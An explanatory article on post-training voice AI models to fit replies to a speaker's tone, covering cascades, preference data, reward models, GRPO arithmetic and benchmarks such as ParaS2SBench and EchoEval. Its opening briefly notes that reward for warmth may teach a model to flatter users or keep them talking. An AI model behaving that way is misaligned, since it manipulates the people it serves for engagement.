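# Training Voice Models to Respond to How People Speak

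## What a voice conveys and how a voice model is trained

A voice model is an AI system that people talk to aloud and that answers in speech, such as the voice modes of ChatGPT and Gemini. Most benchmarks for these systems test whether the model understood the words and answered them correctly. Since about 2024, a smaller line of research has also tried to make the reply depend on how the person spoke, for instance whether they sounded angry or whether the voice was a child's. Developers do this after the model's main training, by showing it good replies or by rewarding replies that score well. Someone has to decide which replies are good, and a model rewarded for sounding warm may also learn to flatter people or keep them talking.

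### What a transcript leaves out

*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a project of National Taiwan University and the Chinese technology company ByteDance, gives a simple example. A user tells the model, "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house." If the user sounds happy, a cheerful remark about the new shops and restaurants is appropriate. If the user sounds angry, it is better to acknowledge that they are upset and ask what worries them about the mall. The transcript is the same in both cases, so a system that reads only the transcript can only guess which reply fits.

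Paralinguistic cues are what a voice conveys besides words: emotion, sarcasm, pace, apparent age, gender and accent. Prosody (the melody, rhythm and stress of speech) conveys several of these.

Older voice assistants lose the cues because they are cascades, in which a speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, a text model composes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer out. The benchmark paper *C3* (2025) points out that intonation disappears at the first step, so the text model has to work without it. *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (2020), a survey, describes the same problem in speech translation as an independence assumption. If X is the audio, S the transcript and T the output, a cascade assumes that T is independent of X given S. Once the transcript is fixed, nothing else in the recording can affect the output, however good the text model is.

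A comparison by Yang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much is lost when the text model receives only the speaker's words. An automatic scoring system rated how well replies suited the speaker, and the plain cascade averaged 3.18 out of 5. A similar cascade, which added a written label for the speaker's style to the transcript, averaged 4.73. The text model could evidently produce a fitting answer when the label identified the speaker as angry. The second cascade also had a perfect transcript and chose a speaking style for its reply, so the label does not account for the whole gap.

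A speech-to-speech model takes in speech and produces speech without first reducing the input to a transcript. Software cuts the recording into short slices and encodes each as a token, a unit the model handles much as a text model handles a piece of a word. The model predicts tokens one at a time, and a decoder turns the audio tokens back into sound. The model therefore receives whatever the encoding preserves of the speaker's tone, and it generates the tone of its reply along with the words. Some designs also use text. Kimi-Audio, the open model that Yang and colleagues trained further, processes a stream of text tokens alongside the audio.

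Commercial developers already advertise voice models that adapt how they speak. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), GPT-Realtime-2 can speak calmly while it resolves an issue, "empathetically when a user is frustrated", or in an upbeat way when it confirms that something worked. The two benchmarks OpenAI cites for that release cover reasoning and the handling of conversations over several turns; neither measures whether the tone of a reply suits the speaker. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, which covers Gemini 3.8 Live, describes an "affective dialog" setting that developers can switch on to let Gemini adapt its response style to the expression and tone of the input. Bonifacic's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's July 2026 voice mode slows down when the user asks, which is easier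 than responding to tone because the request is in the words.

A model can receive a speaker's tone without using it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested models that take in speech directly. It removed information from their internal representations and measured how much worse they performed. Removing what the models had encoded about the text reduced performance to nearly zero, while removing the acoustic information did far less damage. Ultravox, one of the models, lost 15.7% on a sentiment task that used synthetic speech and only 3.1% on emotion in natural dialogue. The larger figure may partly reflect quirks of the synthetic voices. The paper concludes that the models have the acoustic information but mostly do not use it. It proposes addressing this in training, with material such as a sincere and a sarcastic reading of the same sentence.

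### Post-training, from examples to scores

A model's main training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token across a very large body of text and audio. This gives it language and general knowledge but no particular way of treating a caller. Developers then shape its behaviour through post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning.

In fine-tuning, developers collect prompts together with replies they consider good, and adjust the model's parameters to make those replies more probable. A skilled writer can supply the examples for a text model, but a voice model needs recordings with the right words and the right delivery for the way the user spoke. Yang and colleagues describe such material as scarce and expensive, because existing collections of spoken dialogue seldom show how the style of an answer should depend on the style of a question. Even with more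 data, fine-tuning shows the model only good replies, so it gets no direct information about which of its own replies are bad, or how bad.

A preference pair, one form of training data, consists of two replies to the same prompt and a label for which is better. Most people find it easier to choose between two replies than to produce an ideal one. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Benchmarking Spoken Dialogue Rewards with Modality and Colloquialness*, assembled over 11,000 pairs for training. Most pair a real human conversation with a synthetic version of the same words, so that only the sound differs. In the rest, one synthetic voice reads both a stiff, written-sounding script and a looser rewrite with fillers and fragments. The team decided in advance that human speech is better than synthetic speech and that the looser script is better than the stiff one, so nobody had to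 judge each pair. This makes the data easy to produce, but it also builds the team's own preference into every label.

There are two ways to use such pairs. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains the model on them directly. For each pair it compares the model's current probability for each reply with the probability the starting model gave it. The loss falls when the preferred reply has gained more, relative to the start, than the rejected one:

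loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p₁(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p₁(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] )

In this formula, p₁ is the probability the current model assigns to a reply, p₀ is the probability the starting model assigns to it, σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. DPO is simple and takes fairly little compute. In its basic form, though, it trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the model never generates new replies and gets feedback on them during training.

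The other way is to train a second model, called a reward model, on the pairs to give any reply a numerical score. Lu and colleagues use the standard method, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the reward model gives two replies the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first is better is σ(r₁ − r₂). A lead of one point means a probability of about 73%, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded preferences.

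The calculation uses only the difference between the two scores in each pair, so the scores can drift. In speech, the reward model may then start scoring clean studio recordings higher than noisy ones, however good the conversation is. Lu and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each pair of scores towards a balance around zero.

They also compared their reward model with general audio models that had no such training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong 2025 general model from Google, picked the more colloquial dialogue 98.8% of the time, a choice it could make from the wording. When the words were identical and it had to pick the human recording over the synthetic one, it was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the larger of the team's own reward models. Some advantage was to be expected because the team's model had trained on pairs of this kind. Even so, the drop in Gemini's accuracy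 suggests that a general model asked to score speech relies heavily on the words.

A general model with a written scoring guide, or a chain of specialised models, can also do the scoring in place of human raters. Such an automatic judge can be slow, so Yang and colleagues trained a faster reward model to reproduce their judge's scores. It is also unclear whether an automatic judge's scores match those people would give.

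### How GRPO turns scores into training

Once a reward model can score any reply, a language model can learn by trial and error through reinforcement learning. The language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Training also needs something to compare each score with, because if every reply to an easy request gets a 4, another 4 doesn't show that the reply was better than usual.

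The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, answers this with yet another network, which learns to predict how well a reply is likely to score. That network is typically about as large as the model in training. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek did away with it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about mathematical reasoning. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, has the model answer the same prompt several times and uses the group's average as the point of comparison. The quantity that drives the training is the advantage:

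advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers the angry version of the mall sentence eight times, and the reward model gives the replies made-up scores of 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The scores add up to 26, so the mean is 3.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 13.5. Dividing by eight gives a variance of about 1.69, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.30.

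| Score | Replies | Distance from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | +1.75 | +1.35 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.75 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.25 | −0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | −2.25 | −1.73 |

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Here, a reply that scored 3 becomes slightly less probable, but in a group with lower scores it would have become more probable. If all eight replies had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

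Every token in a reply receives the same advantage. If the reply that scored 1 opened with a cheerful "That's wonderful!" and then asked a sensible question, the question loses probability along with the opening. In a spoken reply, the tokens that carry the words also receive the same advantage as those that carry the tone. Training can distinguish which part mattered only over many groups.

*OR Else* (2026) notes that how informative the advantages are depends on the size of the group, how varied the scores are and the convention for computing the standard deviation. The convention makes little difference here. Dividing the 13.5 by seven instead of eight, as many statistics packages do, raises the standard deviation to 1.39 and lowers the best replies' advantage to +1.26. Very low variation has a larger effect. Seven 3s and a single 4 have a standard deviation of only 0.33, so the 4 receives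 an advantage of about +2.65, nearly twice what a 5 received in the mixed group. With a noisy judge, that one-point lead could easily be an accident. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias and a proposal to drop the division. However, dropping it gives less weight to hard prompts where most attempts fail and one or two succeed, and those may be the most useful for training.

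Two further techniques keep training from changing the model too much in response to the scores. The first is clipping. For each token, the method divides the updated model's probability by the probability the model gave that token when it produced the reply, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Clipping sets a band around 1, say from 0.8 to 1.2, and moving the ratio past the band in the rewarded direction does not improve the objective further. For a reply that scored 5, raising a token's ratio from 1 to 1.2 improves the objective, but raising it to 1.5 adds nothing more. For the reply that scored 1, lowering the ratio improves the objective only until it reaches 0.8. If an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the limit does not apply, so training can fully correct it.

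Clipping restrains each step, but many small steps can still move a model far from where it started. The second device, the KL penalty, restrains the total distance. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. GRPO subtracts a multiple of it from the objective, comparing the current model with a reference copy, usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeekMath* computes it for each token as x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability divided by the current model's. The result is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. For example, it is about 0.31 if the current model has halved a token's probability and about 0.19 if it has doubled it.

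Developers have to set the weight of the penalty by experiment. DeepSeek used 0.04 for mathematics. Yang and colleagues chose 0.2 for speech after finding that their model lost much of its general conversational ability with no penalty and learned less about responding to tone when the penalty was too large.

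## What it means for a reply to fit the speaker's voice

GRPO makes high-scoring replies more probable whatever the scores measure, so training a model to respond to tone first requires a definition of a reply that suits the speaker. The simplest definition is a test in which the words stay the same, the voice changes, and an evaluator judges whether the reply should change and whether it does. If someone asks "Who is the president of the US?", the answer should be the same whether they sound cheerful or furious. The reply to the sentence about the new mall near the user's house should change, so a model that congratulates the angry speaker fails the test.

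Checking whether the reply changes is fairly mechanical, since a tester can play both recordings to the model and compare the answers. But before the test can start, someone has to decide whether the reply should change, which is a judgement about conversation.

### Fit in content and fit in delivery

Fit in content is how well the words of a reply suit both what the speaker said and how they sounded. Fit in delivery is how well the reply's tone, pace and emotion suit the speaker and the situation. Asking the angry speaker what worries them about the mall fits in content, but it would still grate if said in a cheerful voice.

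Yang and colleagues collected ratings that give an idea of how much delivery matters by itself. They had four speech synthesisers read the same well-chosen replies, and human experts scored each one from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the user's speech. The best synthesiser averaged 4.47 and the worst 3.97. The weaker voices mostly sounded flat, so flatness lowered the score by about half a point. Replies that the team deliberately spoiled averaged 1.27, but these could have tone-deaf words, an unsuitable style or both, so the ratings don't show how much a wrong tone lowers the score when the words are right.

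A model can recognise an emotion or sound natural and still give a reply that doesn't fit the speaker's voice. The EchoMind benchmark keeps the transcript fixed and varies only the vocal style. Chen, Chen and colleagues note in *TASTE2* (2026) that it showed models can perceive a cue and still not adapt their reply to it. Lu and colleagues trained a reward model that scores human recordings above synthetic ones, but a human-sounding "That's wonderful!" is still the wrong answer to an angry person. The name of Yang and colleagues' "naturalness" score can mislead, because it refers to how naturally the reply follows from the user's speech.

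Fit also differs from obeying an instruction about style. In the dataset for *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025), the user asks the model to speak a sentence and then repeat it in a named style. *StyleBench* (2026) has users ask for more or less of an emotion, speed, volume or pitch over several turns. The text of the answer stays the same throughout, so only the sound can vary. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can do well on tests of this kind and still choose badly when the user hasn't named a style. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,001 spoken queries in Chinese and English, covers fine control of style but also includes a task in which the model has to work out the cues from the user's speech and reply with suitable words and tone.

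### Guessing from the words

If someone who sounds upset says that their dog died, a warm reply is weak evidence that the model registered their voice, because the words alone suggest that they are upset. Guessing a speaker's state from the words while ignoring the sound is called a lexical shortcut. It works often enough in ordinary conversation to hide the fact that the model is ignoring the sound.

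In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested six audio models by varying the emotion in the words and the emotion in the voice separately. When the words were neutral or absent, the models tended to label the speaker neutral. When words and voice agreed, having both helped only a little, and when they conflicted, the models failed to tell the emotions apart. The experiment measured how well 2025 models recognized emotion, not how they replied to it, but a model that makes so little use of the voice to name an emotion is unlikely to make much use of it in a reply.

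A contrastive pair is the same sentence spoken in two ways that call for different replies, so a model that relies only on the words cannot get both right. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), which studies what audio models retain of a speaker's style, uses recordings of the same person speaking the same text in different styles, including happy, sad, whispered and carefully enunciated. These recordings are useful for checking whether a model registers a difference in style. But a carefully enunciated request and a casual one may well deserve the same answer, so a test of whether replies fit the voice also needs sentences whose right reply depends on how they are spoken.

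### How ParaS2SBench applies the test

Yang and colleagues built ParaS2SBench, the benchmark in the ParaS2S project, from such sentences. An LLM first writes a sentence and names two contrasting ways of speaking it. There are four kinds of contrast:

| Cue | Sentence | Two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house." | Happy, angry |
| Sarcasm | "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!" | Sincere, sarcastic |
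| Age | "I need instructions on buying stock with my money." | Adult, child |
| Gender | "Help me pick workout clothes for the gym." | Male, female |

The sincere compliment calls for thanks, for example, and the sarcastic one for an apology and a question about what was missing.

The LLM then applies three filters to each candidate and discards any sentence that fails one. For relevance, it writes a reply to each version and judges whether the replies differ significantly, which removes the question about the president. An LLM therefore decides whether the reply should change, and for age and gender it keeps only requests that it would answer differently for a child, a man or a woman. The reasonableness filter removes odd combinations, such as a male voice asking for cervical cancer screening. For neutrality, the LLM judges whether the sentence is more likely in one of the two styles and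 keeps it only if it can't tell. "Wow! That's big news!" fails because almost anyone would say it with surprise, whereas "I just got a call from my boss" fits either style.

Speech synthesisers turn the surviving sentences into audio. Software rejects clips whose words are wrong or whose emotion is too faint. For the test set, three human annotators then keep only the clips with the correct words and style. The team used the same pipeline to produce training prompts but skipped the human check, which they judged too expensive at that scale.

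The benchmark also includes human speech from two existing collections with emotion labels. IEMOCAP consists largely of acted scenes between two people, and MELD consists of clips from the television series *Friends*. The team also looked for recordings that would test age and gender, but found too few in which the speaker's age or gender would affect the answer.

There are 2,690 prompts and 3,890 utterances. The synthetic part has 300 sentences for each of the four cues, each in two versions, which makes 2,400 utterances. The other 1,490 are human clips that each appear once, so only the synthetic part keeps the words constant while the voice changes. The filters for the human clips cover length and relevance but not neutrality, so the words of a clip may reveal the speaker's emotion.

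### Why a model that ignores the voice scores about 3

The team's automatic judge gives each reply a single score for content and delivery together. A reply gets a 5 if it responds to the speaker's cue in a fitting tone. If the content is right but the delivery adds nothing, it gets a 4. A reply that has the emotion backwards, such as a cheerful answer to a sad person, gets a 1.

Now suppose a model always answers the mall sentence with a cheerful "That's wonderful!" It gets a 5 for the happy version and a 1 for the angry one, an average of 3. Yang and colleagues report that existing models often showed this pattern, and their averages are not far from 3:

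| System | Synthetic pairs | Human clips | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cascade | 3.02 | 3.49 | 3.18 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.89 | 1.27 | 2.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.25 | 3.61 | 3.37 |
| GPT-4o | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.40 |
| Gemini | 3.45 | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| Cascade given the speaker's style | 4.71 | 4.77 | 4.73 |

The plain cascade's 3.02 on the synthetic pairs is almost exactly what a system that ignores the voice should get. GPT-4o, which receives the audio, scored about a quarter of a point higher. If every pair had received either two 5s or a 5 and a 1, GPT-4o would have adapted its reply on about one pair in seven, and Gemini on between one in five and one in four. Real scores are less clear-cut. A model that gives both speakers the same mechanical sympathy might get two 3s, which average 3 just as a 5 and a 1 do, so the average alone can't distinguish the two cases.

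The cascade did better on the human clips, although it had no more access to the voice there. The likely reasons are that the neutrality filter didn't apply to those clips and that each clip appears only once, so a lucky guess isn't offset by a 1 on a second version. The overall averages therefore make the models look somewhat more responsive than they were on the pairs. Ignoring the voice doesn't explain a score as low as Kimi-Audio's 1.27, which is probably too low, since human raters gave it 2.25 on a sample of the human clips.

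Those raters, ten people from outside the project, scored 30 prompts per category. They gave the plain cascade 3.23 and GPT-4o's voice mode 3.56, slightly higher than the judge's scores for the cascade and a similar GPT-4o model. Yang and colleagues suggest that ordinary listeners may tolerate tone-deaf replies better than the benchmark's criteria imply. The comparison doesn't include GPT-Realtime-2 or Gemini 3.8 Live, so it doesn't show how current commercial systems would score.

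The benchmark also cannot detect when a model reacts to tone that it should ignore, because the relevance filter removes sentences for which the voice should make no difference. Such a model might, for instance, console a tired-sounding person who only wanted a train time. A model trained to do well on this benchmark could plausibly learn to comment on everyone's mood.

### Measuring whether the reply changes

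Comparing a model's replies with each other can show whether they change at all, without a judge to decide which reply is right. In *Sympatheia*, Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for their own voice model, also called Sympatheia, and six others. They gave the models emotionally neutral spoken questions and separately told them what the user was feeling, for example with the written sentence "The user is angry." They then changed only the stated emotion and measured how similar the replies were in meaning and wording. Lower similarity means the model varied its replies more.

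ROUGE-L measures how similar two texts are in wording, using the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, and is 1 for identical texts. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.65, so its replies stayed much the same whatever the user was supposed to feel, while Sympatheia scored 0.22. All the models scored much higher on similarity in meaning, with 0.92 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.80 for Sympatheia. Sympatheia had an advantage because its training data included 500 neutral questions with 12 replies each, one for every emotion.

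A model can vary its replies without making them fit the speaker. OSUM-EChat, another of the models, varied its replies slightly more than Qwen3-Omni on both measures. But when 20 people rated how well the replies adapted to the stated emotion, OSUM-EChat averaged 2.18 out of 5 and Qwen3-Omni 3.32. Similarity scores are therefore most useful for detecting a model that gives everyone the same answer, and are little help in detecting one that changes its answer for the worse.

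Dindar and colleagues also checked delivery by correlating acoustic features of the replies with the stated emotion's arousal, meaning how activated or calm it is. The correlation between arousal and pitch variation was 0.46 for Sympatheia's replies and 0.14 or less for the other models' replies, so the other models' voices changed little between, say, an excited user and a tired one.

In all these comparisons the user's voice was neutral and the instructions supplied the emotion. They therefore test how a model responds once it knows how the user feels, not whether it can tell by listening. Many models did poorly even so. On an automatic empathy score out of 5, Qwen3-Omni got 2.59 here, compared with 4.69 on recordings where the users sounded emotional and the team had also written the users' words to match. Qwen3-Omni was also the judge, so the absolute scores call for some caution, but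 the gap suggests that emotional wording makes the task much easier.

### VStyle and EchoEval

*VStyle* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests speaking style in Chinese and English through four tasks: controlling acoustic attributes, following instructions in everyday language, playing a role, and implicit empathy. Only the empathy task requires the model to infer a suitable style, because the user names or describes it in the others. An automatic judge scores whether the reply has the right words, matches the intended style, and sounds natural.

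Newer models score close to the maximum on the English empathy task. *EchoChat* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores out of 5 for anger, sadness, anxiety and joy. Qwen3-Omni scored between 4.95 and 5.00, and Covo-Audio between 4.80 and 4.97. EchoChat, which the team trained to reason about the user's state before replying, scored between 4.96 and 5.00. The older Qwen2.5-Omni scored between 2.73 and 3.55. The test therefore separates older models from newer ones, but it can no longer rank the best. The scores are also averages for each emotion, so they don't show whether a model would have answered the same words differently if they had been spoken in another voice.

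Wang and colleagues built a harder benchmark, EchoEval, with 1,000 utterances that people wrote and 20 professional actors recorded. They kept a recording only if three annotators agreed, without consulting each other, that it conveyed the intended emotion. The utterances fall into five types, and the table gives the scores out of 10 for how well two models described what the speaker was feeling and how it showed in the voice:

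| Type | What makes it hard | Utterances | Qwen3-Omni | EchoChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | The speaker never states the emotion, so context has to supply it | 220 | 6.71 | 8.41 |
| Audio-dominant | The words are neutral and only the voice carries the emotion | 220 | 5.83 | 7.79 |
| High-arousal | The emotion is intense and the reply has to allow for that | 220 | 8.64 | 8.87 |
| Modality conflict | Words and voice disagree, as in sarcasm or self-mockery | 220 | 5.90 | 7.36 |
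| Emotional shift | The emotion changes partway through the utterance | 120 | 7.33 | 8.73 |

Qwen3-Omni did worst when the words were neutral or contradicted the voice, cases where a model cannot rely on the words alone. This weakness did not show in its near-perfect VStyle scores.

EchoEval's scores for the replies themselves are better, with Qwen3-Omni averaging 4.00 out of 5 for content and 4.80 for audio. The audio score combines whether the voice suits the situation with how intelligible and natural it is, so a clear, pleasant voice can earn part of the score without adapting to the speaker.

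The results also show that models that are better at recognizing emotion do not always give better replies. Kimi-Audio scored 6.67 out of 10 for perception and 6.87 for its replies. OpenS2S, a model built for empathetic conversation, scored only 2.86 for perception but 7.67 for its replies. OpenS2S may be bad at describing emotions on request. It may also have a gentle manner that suits most of the speakers in the test, many of whom are upset. Recording each sentence again in a different emotion would help to settle this, because a model that is always gentle would then be gentle with cheerful speakers too. But as far as the description of the procedure shows, EchoEval's actors recorded each sentence for only one target emotion.

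EchoEval has no categories for age or gender, which ParaS2SBench covers with synthetic voices. Neither benchmark tests accent. Both score a reply to a single utterance, so neither covers a caller who loses patience over several turns.

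## Turning fit into a reward

ParaS2SBench scores finished models. GRPO requires the same kind of score during training, for several replies to each of thousands of prompts, which is far more than people could rate by hand. Yang and colleagues presented a training method that addresses this problem at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on good examples, trained a reward model to copy their automatic judge, and then ran GRPO with that reward model. The quality of the judge matters most, because its scores determine which replies the training reinforces.

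### How the judge scores a reply

The simplest automatic judge would be a single audio model that takes the user's recording and the reply and returns a score. Yang and colleagues found that such judges hallucinate style, reporting a tone of voice the recording doesn't have. Their own judge splits the work among several models. Suppose a user says the mall sentence angrily and the voice model answers "That's wonderful!" in a bright voice.

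1. Whisper-V3, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, transcribes both recordings.
2. Classifiers label the user's voice. Two of them, built on a model of emotional speech called Emotion2vec, label emotion and sarcasm. Two others label age and gender.
3. AudioReasoner, an audio model that reasons in text before it answers, writes a description of the reply's tone.
4. A text model receives the transcripts, the labels, the description and the rubric. It gives a very brief reason and a score from 1 to 5.

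In this case the text model is given a cheerful reply to an angry user, which the rubric scores as 1. A reply gets a 2 if it treats a fearful user as sad or answers a sad user flatly. Mechanical empathy and awkward praise get a 3. A neutral answer to a neutral question gets a 4, while a happy or sad answer to the same question gets a 3, so the rubric takes off only one point for unprompted emotion.

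Dividing the work makes errors easier to trace, since a developer can check whether a strange score came from a wrong label or from the text model's judgement. It also lets a text model judge what suits a conversation, which text models do better than audio models. The drawback is that the judge is itself a cascade, so if a classifier labels an angry user as neutral, the text model scores the reply against the wrong situation. The text model also misses anything the labels leave out, such as hesitation.

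### Training the classifiers to ignore the words

Classifiers, like dialogue models, can take lexical shortcuts. In ordinary recordings people mostly say sad things sadly, so a classifier can get most of its training examples right from the words alone. *Aligning Paralinguistic Understanding and Generation in Speech LLMs via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists lexical shortcuts, along with scarce data and difficult annotation, among the main obstacles to using vocal cues.

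Yang and colleagues' remedy, PolyTone, is to fine-tune the classifiers on the same words spoken in many styles. Suppose each sentence appears equally often in six emotions. A classifier that uses only the words can do no better than give each emotion a probability of one sixth, so its average loss cannot fall below the natural logarithm of 6, about 1.79. It can reduce the loss further only by using the sound, so training pushes it to do that. ParaS2SBench applies the same logic when it tests dialogue models with contrastive pairs.

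### How closely the judge agrees with people

Yang and colleagues checked the judge by comparing its scores with those of human experts. The table gives the correlation for four versions. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in human scores that the judge's scores account for.

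| Judge | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| One audio model that scores the recordings directly | 0.618 | 38% |
| Chain of models, without PolyTone | 0.701 | 49% |
| Chain of models, with PolyTone | 0.723 | 52% |
| Chain of models, given the user's true style | 0.776 | 60% |

Most of the improvement over the single audio model comes from dividing the work. PolyTone adds only 0.022, which might disappear with another sample of replies. Replacing the classifiers' guesses with the true labels adds a further 0.053, roughly the loss from misjudging the user's voice. The remaining gap between 0.776 and 1 must have other causes, such as a poor description of the reply's tone, a questionable reading of the rubric, or disagreement among the experts.

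The team scores the benchmark with true labels, because it knows which style each synthetic prompt should have. It uses predicted labels for the reward so that it can also score recordings nobody has labelled, which makes the reward somewhat less accurate than the benchmark.

These correlations probably overstate how well the judge can rank eight replies from one model to one prompt, which is what GRPO needs. The paper's November 2025 version reports an overall correlation of 0.773 from a test in which three experts scored replies to 200 prompts for each cue. Some replies were well-chosen answers in four synthetic voices, others came from three speech-to-speech models, and one set contained answers that the team had deliberately spoiled. The judge's average score was 4.65 for the best set and 1.23 for the spoiled one. Any competent judge can separate those two sets, and doing so raises the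 correlation. The team also discarded replies that all three experts scored differently, which removed some of the hardest ones. The eight replies that GRPO compares may differ much less than the replies in this test.

The judge was also less sensitive to delivery than the experts. The experts' average scores for the best and worst synthetic voices differed by half a point, while the judge's differed by only 0.19 (4.65 and 4.46).

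Some of the judge's other errors matter less. It rated the three speech-to-speech models about a point higher than the experts did on emotion, and about 0.6 lower on gender. GRPO compares each score only with others in its group, so a judge that is equally generous to every reply, or uses only part of the scale, does little harm as long as it ranks the replies correctly. But the scores are whole numbers, so if the judge separates an expressive voice from a flat one by only 0.19 on average, it must often give both the same score. GRPO then gets no information about which delivery was better.

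### Why training starts with examples

Yang and colleagues took inspiration from DeepSeek-R1, a text model whose developers used reinforcement learning to teach reasoning without example solutions. They asked whether a model could learn sensitivity to tone the same way and found that Kimi-Audio needed examples first.

GRPO learns only from the model's own replies, so the model has to produce a fitting reply before training can reinforce it. If the model gives the angry speaker a fitting reply once in a thousand attempts, about 0.8% of groups of eight will contain one. In nearly all the remaining groups, all eight replies are tone-deaf and score 1, so the model learns nothing from them. If it gives a fitting reply one time in five, about 83% of groups will contain at least one. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a modest amount of supervised training can get the model from learning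 nothing to learning steadily.

To make the examples, an LLM received the words and speaking style of a training prompt, and wrote the most suitable reply and a description of its tone. A speech synthesiser, gpt-4o-mini-tts, then read each reply ten times, because its results varied. Software rejected the versions with misread words, and a person picked the best of the rest. This gave 10,000 examples, or about 100 hours of audio. Because the LLM got the speaking style from a label, its replies are like those of the cascade that is given the speaker's style. Fine-tuning teaches Kimi-Audio to produce such replies from the sound alone.

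Fine-tuning lasted only two passes through the data. When Yang and colleagues tried more than ten, the model began to give short answers like those in the examples, even to people who had asked for detail. This is a common result of overfitting. The examples were meant to teach the model how to respond to tone, but it also learned to copy their length.

### Copying the judge into a reward model

The judge is too slow to use during GRPO, since scoring even a small batch of replies takes several minutes, so Yang and colleagues used it in advance. They had the fine-tuned model answer up to 10,000 prompts 32 times each, with settings that made the replies vary, and the judge scored all of the replies, about 320,000. The model already answered differently depending on the speaker's style, but unreliably, so its replies included both the good and bad examples the reward model needed to learn the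 difference.

The reward model started as Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It receives the user's recording, the reply and the rubric, and outputs the score as a single character. It learns the score itself, rather than learning from pairs of replies as Lu and colleagues' reward model did, so a 4 means the same thing for every prompt, as far as the judge is consistent.

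Copying only the judge's score discards the written reason for it. Two replies can both get a 2, one for being flat and the other for mistaking fear for sadness. The score doesn't show which fault to correct, so the model can only learn this in training by trying many replies. *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy* (2026), which names ParaS2S as the closest earlier work, replaces the score with a written description of how empathetic the reply was, which the model uses to reflect on its answer.

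Qwen2.5-Omni is a surprising choice for detecting tone, since its benchmark score suggests that it seldom adapted its replies to the voice. The training data should counteract that weakness, because a cheerful reply to the mall sentence gets a high score for the happy user and a low one for the angry user. A reward model that ignored the user's voice could not predict both scores.

It is less certain how closely the reward model needs to match the judge. In the November 2025 version, the team found that about 10 hours of labelled prompts were enough to train a reward model whose scores correlated at about 0.7 with the judge's. The judge's scores correlate at about 0.72 with people's. If the reward model's errors are unrelated to the judge's, its correlation with people would be roughly 0.7 × 0.72, or about 0.5. That is lower than the 0.618 of the single audio model that the team rejected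 as a judge. Training the reward model on all 320,000 scores should bring it closer to the judge, but it is unlikely to agree with people much better than the judge does.

### The GRPO run

For the final stage, Yang and colleagues generated 100,000 spoken prompts and discarded their transcripts and style labels. They then transcribed the prompts with Whisper, because Kimi-Audio takes in text alongside audio. The team calls this speech unlabelled, and GRPO used no labels. But the prompts had passed the benchmark's relevance filter, so the model got little practice with ordinary requests for which the voice makes no difference.

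Each training step used 32 prompts with eight replies each, so the reward model scored 256 replies per step. The run used eight Nvidia H100 processors, which is modest hardware by the standards of large models.

When the team varied the main settings, performance dropped sharply with fewer than eight replies per group, and larger groups brought no further gain. With two replies per prompt, both often got the same score. Suppose half of a model's replies score 5, 20% score 4, 15% score 3, 10% score 2 and 5% score 1. Two replies will then tie about a third of the time, and eight will all tie in only about one group in 250. Even when two replies get different scores, the formula always gives them advantages of +1 and −1, so a 5 against a 1 has no more effect than a 4 against a 3.

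Larger batches of prompts continued to help, with diminishing returns. The team set the KL penalty at 0.2 because the model had lost general ability on VoiceBench, a set of spoken questions and instructions that covers everyday topics and specialist knowledge. The reward doesn't prevent this loss, because the rubric scores how well a reply suits the speaker, not whether its facts are right. Without the penalty, a model could lose much of its knowledge with no drop in reward.

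### What the training achieved

The table compares Kimi-Audio, before and after each stage, with the cascade that receives the speaker's true style. The listeners are the outside raters, who had not seen the rubric.

| System | Judge, synthetic pairs | Judge, human clips | Judge, overall | Listeners, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 2.89 | 1.27 | 2.35 | 2.70 |
| After supervised training | 4.08 | 3.71 | 3.96 | 4.00 |
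| After GRPO | 4.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 4.30 |
| Cascade given the speaker's style | 4.71 | 4.77 | 4.73 | 4.92 |

Yang and colleagues report an overall score of 4.38, but the six category scores behind it average 4.35. In their conference abstract, they report a 10% gain over supervised training, which matches the lower figure.

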